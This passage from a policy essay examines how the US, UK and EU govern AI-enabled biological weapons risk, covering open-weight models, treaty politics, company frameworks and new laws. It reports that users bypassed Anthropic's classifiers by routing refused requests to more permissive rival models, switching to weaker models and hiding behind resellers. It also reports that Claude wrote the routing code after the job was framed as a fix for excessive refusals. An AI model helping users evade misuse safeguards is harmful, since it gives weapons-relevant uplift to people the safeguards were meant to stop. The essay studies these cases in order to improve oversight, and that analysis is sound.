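where $U_{\text{frontier}}(t)$ is the uplift that the best closed model would give at time $t$ with no safeguards. In other words, the attacker gets the help that a leading model could have given some months earlier. By January 2026, for example, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher in general ability than o3, one of the strongest models available when the laboratory trial began.

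On this view, safeguards at the leading companies provide a delay of four to ten months, which is valuable if governments use it to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening. The White House replaced its screening framework fifteen months after its own deadline, a delay longer than any of the lags in the table.

High training costs may not keep the list of developers short for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, a little over a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4 and far below the general reporting threshold that Biden's order had set. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores more than 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the index. Training the most capable models still costs a great deal, but a company a few months behind can use methods that others have already worked out.

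Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so requests from the American or British government have little effect on their developers. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, points out that many developers outside the United States have not made the commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have, and wants the United States and China to agree on shared norms. CAISI can examine a Chinese open-weight model without an agreement, as it did after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but by then anyone could get a copy. American companies contribute to the problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 in April 2026.

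The argument that governments could rely on a small number of developers never applied to biological design tools, which are small enough that university laboratories build many of them. The University of Washington, for example, developed RFdiffusion, a widely used protein design program, and made it free to download in 2023. A government that wanted safeguards on such tools would have to deal with hundreds of research groups in many countries, most of which publish their work as a matter of principle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a growing number of companies now offer biological design through websites while keeping the models to themselves. Those companies can check who their customers are, but outsiders find it harder to learn what the models can do.

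## Domestic politics, company interests and rivalry with China

The weakness of the biological weapons treaty, the speed of AI progress and the small number of developers are reasons to think that working through companies would be effective. Governments also choose policies because the law makes them easy, because they lack the staff for anything more ambitious, or because industry prefers them. Officials seldom give these reasons in public, so the evidence for them comes mostly from budgets, votes, company letters and the policies that survived when a new American president took office in 2025.

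### What a president can do without Congress

A US treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026), so 34 can block it if all 100 attend. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997, with only seven more votes than it needed. The United States had signed the convention more than four years earlier. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in 1994, and a small group of opponents was still holding it up when Hathaway (2008) described the case in the *Yale Law Journal*.

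Presidents usually avoid this procedure. Treaties of this kind make up less than 7 percent of the international agreements the United States has made since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Most of the others are executive agreements, which need no Senate vote and often rest on a law Congress has already passed. But Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* notes that presidents have sent most arms control agreements to the Senate, which has sometimes insisted on it. A new treaty on AI and biological weapons would probably have had to go to the Senate too.

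Agreements with companies required no vote in Congress. Biden's staff negotiated the July 2023 commitments, and his executive order that October relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The commitments had a little legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

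The Senate's two-thirds rule gave US officials a good reason not to start with a treaty, but it did not prevent smaller international steps, because a president can join a non-binding text without asking the Senate. The United States did so at Bletchley and Seoul, and it could have proposed something similar to the members of either weapons convention. In Britain, a government needs no special majority to ratify a treaty, and after July 2024 Labour had enough seats in the House of Commons to pass its promised AI bill.

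The American policy was also easy to undo because Congress had not enacted it. Trump signed an order ending developers' duty to report their test results, but he could not have repealed a statute that way.

### Who had the models and the staff

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to run Britain's new AI taskforce, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its department was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Hogarth described this shortage in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report published that September. It quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth responded that this had to change if society was to cope with the technology. In 11 weeks he hired researchers with more than 50 years of experience between them, and recruited the head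 of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to his advisory board. By May 2024 the taskforce's successor had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the UK AI Safety Institute (2024).

The companies' main advantage was having the models. They had less expertise in weapons, and *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that they still hired much of it from outside in late 2025. They also needed the government's permission to share some information with foreign colleagues. American export rules cover some unpublished information about dangerous pathogens and toxins, and telling it to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. A licence can take a month or more, while companies under pressure from rivals try to finish their tests in a few weeks.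 In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to make such testing easier, but they also think the rules can encourage it. If a public chatbot gave a foreign user controlled information about a pathogen, its developer might be responsible for an illegal export, so companies that take this possibility seriously have a legal reason to test their models. The United States therefore already had a binding law that could apply to a chatbot's answers about weapons, although Congress had not written it for chatbots.

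A shortage of expertise explains the 2023 arrangement well, because a government can hardly write detailed rules for a technology that almost none of its staff understand. It explains later years less well. By September 2025 Britain's institute had more dedicated researchers than any comparable body in the world, according to David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, but ministers had still not introduced a bill.

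In the United States the shortage was partly a choice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI also struggles to recruit, since leading researchers can earn at least five times the government's pay cap elsewhere, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. But $15 million is less than a sixth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4, and the US government could have afforded to spend more if it had wanted to depend less on companies.

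### What the companies asked for

The July 2023 commitments followed months of behind-the-scenes lobbying and formalised and expanded some measures the companies were already taking, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). The White House had also applied pressure in May, when Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met many of the executives and told them that industry was responsible for making its products safe. The final terms were comfortable for the companies, which had to report certain risks but not eliminate them, and did not need an outside body to approve a release.

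Some companies said they would accept regulation beyond the voluntary commitments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licences for the most powerful models, identity checks on customers and a national registry of high-risk systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate committee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models. Biden said new laws would be necessary. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a response from the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called the promises a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations".

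The companies disagreed more openly once legislators wrote a specific bill. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law, endorsed by Anthropic, that relied more on transparency.

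In March 2025 OpenAI asked the new administration for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. In its submission, the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate later removed it.

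The clearest sign of companies influencing a federal decision on testing came in 2026. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his order on frontier models on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to Trump's own concern that the policy could dull America's technological edge. The calls may have persuaded him or only reinforced what he already believed. The order he signed in June ruled out mandatory licensing.

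Companies' stated positions are therefore consistent with a voluntary policy, especially from 2024 on, but they do much less to explain why governments did not take the issue to the treaty bodies. None of these positions concerned the biological or chemical weapons convention, and a company that wanted fewer domestic rules had little reason to care what delegates to either convention discussed.

In Britain the pressure seems to have come partly from ministers wanting to attract companies. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI firms. This suggests that companies could affect British policy simply because they could invest elsewhere.

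### China and the rejection of global governance

American officials who cite rivalry with China argue that rules slow American companies, that China could then take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than anything the rules might prevent. Vice President JD Vance made the first of these points at a summit in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

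Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, disputes the rivalry argument. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for a lead may not keep it for long. He also expects weaker oversight to make the skills needed for biological weapons more widely available. Even a short lead may still be valuable, particularly in hacking, where a few months can matter a great deal. But the rivalry argument is weakest against a narrow rule on biological testing, because the leading American companies already run such tests before release and a law requiring them to continue would barely slow them down.

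Rivalry had a more direct effect on diplomacy. On 24 September 2025, the day after Trump proposed an AI system to verify the BWC, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also called concern about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation. American diplomats later said the United States would cooperate with "like-minded nations", according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Trump's proposal and Kratsios's speech conflict less than they seem to, because Trump proposed using AI to check on governments, while Kratsios opposed letting an international body govern AI.

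China took nearly the opposite position in the same debate. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI and called for a joint international response to its misuse by terrorists. China has also long supported a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC. Chinese support may have given the Trump administration a reason to stay away. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the AI Action Plan made countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies a policy goal.

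Even a more willing American government would have faced Russian opposition in the UN Security Council. Russia's representative told the Council that it was "at the very least premature" to discuss AI's effects on disarmament and non-proliferation there, and he preferred bodies in which every country has a seat. His objection makes it even less likely that the Council would have extended Resolution 1540 to AI developers if the United States and Britain had asked.

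In India in February 2026, Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance. That June another official, Jacob Helberg, was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Hostility to global governance helps to explain why the United States kept relying on companies after January 2025, but it cannot explain the original choice. Biden's administration welcomed international discussion of AI, and in March 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed without a vote. Yet it did not take the weapons problem to the treaty bodies either.

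Britain did not share the hostility, but its governments favoured multilateral rules in general more readily than they proposed or accepted specific ones. Speaking shortly before Kratsios, Lammy warned the Council of new chemical and biological weapons within reach of "malign actors". In response he offered resilience, the work of AISI and the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is in Britain. He did not propose a treaty or any new legal duty. Seven months earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration, because it said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

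### Researchers and their funders

Biosecurity and AI safety researchers had warned about AI and pathogens before most officials took an interest, and in 2023 governments turned to them for help. Britain's taskforce partnered with RAND and the Center for AI Safety and appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to its advisory board. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

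Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded some of this research and was a large funder of work on both AI risk and biosecurity. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in shaping the reporting requirements in Biden's order, and that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on those subjects. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on CAISI.

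These connections make it likely that researchers helped put biological risk on both governments' agendas and make testing the usual response. They do not show that the advice was wrong or that officials would otherwise have ignored the danger. A department with only one AI researcher would naturally consult people who had studied the problem.

The researchers' influence is a weak explanation for the voluntary approach, because many of them wanted more than voluntary measures. RAND reportedly helped to shape the only rules in these years that placed a general federal duty on frontier developers. The researchers also did not favour testing as a substitute for treaties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, worked on AI safeguards and the BWC at the same time.

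### The change of administration as a test

Many of the officials who had designed the American policy left when Trump returned to office. In February 2025, reports of planned layoffs at NIST seemed to threaten the AI Safety Institute. Its defenders appealed to the new administration's priorities. Fortune (2025) reported their warnings under the heading "A gift to China", and one defender argued that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

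The institute continued as CAISI and kept its work on biological and chemical weapons. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also gave it tasks suited to competition with China, such as evaluating rivals' models and checking them for backdoors. The events of that year are a test of each explanation for the reliance on companies.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2025 | What happened |
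|---|---|---|
| Legal ease | A new president can easily end the executive order, while the company agreements can continue without it | Trump revoked the order on his first day, and the agreements survived |
| Companies' expertise | Testing continues to depend on companies' cooperation | It did |
| Company interest | Compulsory reporting ends, and voluntary testing continues | Both happened |
| Rivalry with China | Compulsory reporting ends, and testing gains a competitive purpose | Both happened |
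| Researchers' influence | Biological and chemical testing fades as advocates of AI safety lose access | The word "safety" went, but the testing stayed |
| Fear of terrorist attacks | Both the testing and the duty to report results continue | The testing stayed, but the duty went |

The first four explanations all fit the events of 2025, so those events cannot show which mattered most. The last two fit less well. If researchers' influence had been the main support for biological testing, an administration that mocked talk of existential risk would probably have dropped it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, attributes the institute's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public. A government moved only by fear of an attack would have had little reason to stop requiring companies to send it test results.

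Fear of an attack does, however, explain which tests survived. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Testing for biological and chemical weapons fit both sets of priorities. Security concerns probably kept it on the institute's list, while dislike of regulation, which many companies shared by then, kept it voluntary.

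In Britain, the Labour government that had promised binding rules renamed its own institute in much the same way. A government could therefore start to talk more about growth and security and less about safety without a change of party. British ministers did, however, keep funding a large institute.

The testing continued in Washington with little political backing. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI in April 2026, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, but its staff kept testing them.

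## How well the safeguards held, and the turn towards binding rules

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The company's safeguards kept some of that work off its best models and let the rest through by design. There are few other public records of how developers' safeguards perform against real users. Earlier that year Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause risky development, while American states and the European Union were starting to turn such promises into law.

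### Five cases from Anthropic

The cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved.

| Work | What the safeguards did | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immunity | Blocked the original requests, though Claude later helped edit related research | Planned at a military research institute |
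| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, while two weaker ones helped for weeks | None specified |
| How viruses in the smallpox family escape immunity | Blocked nothing; Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | A state-associated laboratory |
| An atlas of animal venoms, with software to design related molecules | Largely let the work through | A state-supported research programme |
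| Redesign of toxins by computer | Largely let the work through | A national research programme |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to an online platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

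Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

The classifier did its job in this case, since it blocked every one of the original requests. But the scientists could go elsewhere. If a user can switch freely among $n$ models, the uplift available to that user is roughly that of the most helpful one:

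$$U_{\text{user}} = \max(U_1, U_2, \dots, U_n),$$

where each $U_i$ is the uplift from one model with its safeguards on. Suppose Claude would raise someone's chance of success by 10 percentage points without safeguards and by 1 point with them, while a rival's model would raise it by 8. Claude's safeguards remove 9 points of the help Claude gives, but only 2 points of the help the user can get. (The numbers are invented.)

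Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher from using its better models for the work, so the researcher switched to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and exchanged thousands of messages with them. The company estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning studies, and much less than its better models would have given. That is a success for the safeguards, although outsiders cannot check Anthropic's estimate.

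The other three cases fell outside what the classifiers were built to stop. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were scientists asking about new molecules or about how to weaken a virus. The venom project had an explicit medical aim, including finding new painkillers, but its atlas could also have helped someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm. It now thinks it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

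### What remains unknown

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Its evidence about their motives is suggestive at best. The toxin researcher, for example, told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports, which could indicate a weapons programme or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work. The scientists might not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

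The five cases are also weak evidence of how common such work is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it could only choose from cases it had found. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither figure shows how many users the company missed.

The users hid their locations by reaching Claude through resellers or through servers in the United States. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A company in this position may not know whether a user is a student, a vaccine laboratory or a military institute. It can check how a request is worded, but these requests read much like legitimate research. Identity checks would reveal more, but a private company would then have to judge which foreign institutions to trust.

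These locations are a problem for a policy designed to stop terrorists and lone attackers. Officials had assumed that states needed chatbots less, yet scientists with links to states evaded the controls on American models to use them. This does not prove that the models helped them much. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that frontier models could accelerate them.

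The Biological Weapons Convention has traditionally dealt with suspicions about a state's laboratories. Anthropic said it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and other affected AI companies. It did not publish the countries' names, so other members of the treaty cannot use the disclosure to raise the matter. AI companies have begun to collect evidence about possible state misconduct, and a government that receives it decides whether to pursue it.

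### Safeguards and promises under examination

The UK AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards of every model it has tested, though some now take far more effort to defeat than others.

The companies' written policies have weaknesses too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, rated the policies of twelve companies. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0 percent, if a policy did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

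The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in the four groups, so its overall score was

$$\frac{26+21+41+49}{4} \approx 34\%.$$

That was the highest score of the twelve companies. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18 and xAI 16, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard cannot fully explain the low scores.

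Some of the worst marks were on points that matter for weapons. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Google DeepMind had also made its threshold for these weapons less precise during 2025. An earlier version mentioned detailed scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, while the new one referred only to uplift in "reference scenarios".

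The ratings measure what a company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a document on its test results, although it had promised in its policy to share them. They also did not judge whether the promised procedures would work. The scores are therefore better evidence of how far outsiders can hold a company to its commitments than of how dangerous its models are. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its policy.

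Some developers had not published a policy. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, which makes the GLM open-weight models. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a policy.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment

Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026, in the same revision that separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

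The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that it could not say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. It had expected a crossed threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act. Its main example came from biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor the slower laboratory trials could show that the risk was high.

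The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and Washington now favoured competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND study which concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

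In the new policy, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was weaker than many people had thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. They also report the company's argument that the promise had given it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

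Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think honesty about the limits was better than a promise nobody would keep. They valued the new requirement to publish regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

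Anthropic's argument applies least well to the safeguards against novices making known biological or chemical weapons. The company kept those safeguards, and said it had been able to introduce them on its own at reasonable cost. The argument is stronger for protection against states, where the five cases also suggest that more protection may be needed. An industry that relies on voluntary promises is therefore likely to keep the promises that are cheaper to meet and reconsider the expensive ones.

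A company can still pause without having promised to. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose how long to wait, and no outside body could have required the delay.

### California, New York and the European Union

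California was the first American state to make these promises enforceable. Its law, SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

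A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. The plan must explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside testers. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report serious incidents to the state, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report a grave danger.

SB 53 does not count information that people could easily get elsewhere, which makes its test similar to uplift. But this exception does not apply if the other source is also an AI model of this kind, so a developer cannot dismiss a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too. Several companies' own policies are looser on this point, because they let a company take account of what its competitors have released.

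The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company writes its own plan and may later weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic explained its February 2026 change at length, so such a rule would not have prevented it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a developer to reduce catastrophic risk. That is a fair description of the minimum, but a developer must provide any specific safeguards promised in its plan for as long as they remain there.

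Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than Anthropic's voluntary policy at the time. A company can evidently keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that covers its legal obligations.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version adopts some of California's key definitions. The original bill had already covered mass casualties from chemical and biological weapons.

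New York differs from California mainly in who is in charge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, to make rules as well as enforce them. The department could fill in details without waiting for the legislature, while California's Attorney General can only sue a company that has broken the existing law.

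The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks to examine and requires signatories to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can impose fines.

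California can seek a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European fine is much harder to treat as a minor expense, though even that may worry the largest companies less than losing ground to a rival.

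The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, falls below both thresholds on Epoch AI's estimate, though the European Commission can also designate models below its threshold. Most biological design tools are too small and too specialised for either law to cover. The rules more reliably bind companies that were already making promises than developers that had made none.

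### Proposals in 2026

Anthropic's disclosure increased the pressure for federal rules. Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban "superintelligent" AI, complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said the public needed to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful models for major security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls to replace voluntary consultations with a government review, possibly run by CAISI.

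Harvard's Belfer Center also called in 2026 for mandatory biosecurity tests of AI models. Leading developers already run such tests voluntarily, and the recommendation would make them a legal duty. Congress would have to give an agency the power to enforce that duty.

One bill already before Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The biosecurity bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar would address a later step, obtaining synthetic DNA, by having the Commerce Department regulate the firms that make it.

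On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft, which the company had been circulating. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

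The standard of imminent risk would be hard to meet in biology. In May 2025 Anthropic could say only that it had not ruled the danger out, and a government that could say no more than that would probably lose in court.

In his November essay, Amodei went further and called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

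| Law or proposal | What it would mean for biological and chemical weapons | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A published plan covering expert-level help with such weapons, which the developer must follow | The state's Attorney General, through the courts |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | A published framework for severe risks, which the developer must follow | The Department of Financial Services |
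| EU AI Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, including these weapons | The European Commission |
| Belfer Center recommendation | Compulsory biosecurity tests | An agency that Congress would have to empower |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing of a model's dangers before release | The Department of Energy |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The Commerce Department |
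| Anthropic's draft | Action against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request |
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory risk assessment and outside testing | The government, with power to block training |

Most of these measures would make developer safeguards compulsory. They use the same thresholds, tests and published plans that companies developed voluntarily, which is why Anthropic counts the laws in California, New York and Europe among its policy's successes. None of the measures would make the biological or chemical weapons convention responsible for the safeguards. The laws govern a company's duties to a state or to the EU, and police, intelligence agencies and diplomats still have to deal with any foreign laboratory that evades the company's safeguards.

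### The case for staying voluntary

People who prefer voluntary arrangements can point out that the methods are still immature. Williams and Freund expect safety frameworks to need repeated revision as models become more capable, and they warn the industry against settling on one approach too early. That immaturity is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to impose a general duty to test.

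Binding rules could also make companies less open. California can fine a developer that breaks its own plan, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to make fewer and vaguer promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, though they regard that exposure as the purpose of publishing the commitments. The rules could also discourage thorough testing, since a company that looks harder for dangerous abilities is more likely to find something that triggers a legal duty.

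The September disclosure gives this argument some support. SB 53 requires a report when a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm, or after certain serious losses of control, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the five cases met either condition. Anthropic published them anyway. It might have been more reluctant if each case could have been used against it in a lawsuit. But most other developers have published no similar account, and under a voluntary system nobody can tell whether they found nothing or chose not to publish what they found.

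Regulators could reduce both problems by setting a minimum standard themselves and protecting companies that report failures promptly. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules from January 2027, but it will need people who understand both AI and biology, and other governments have found such people hard to recruit.
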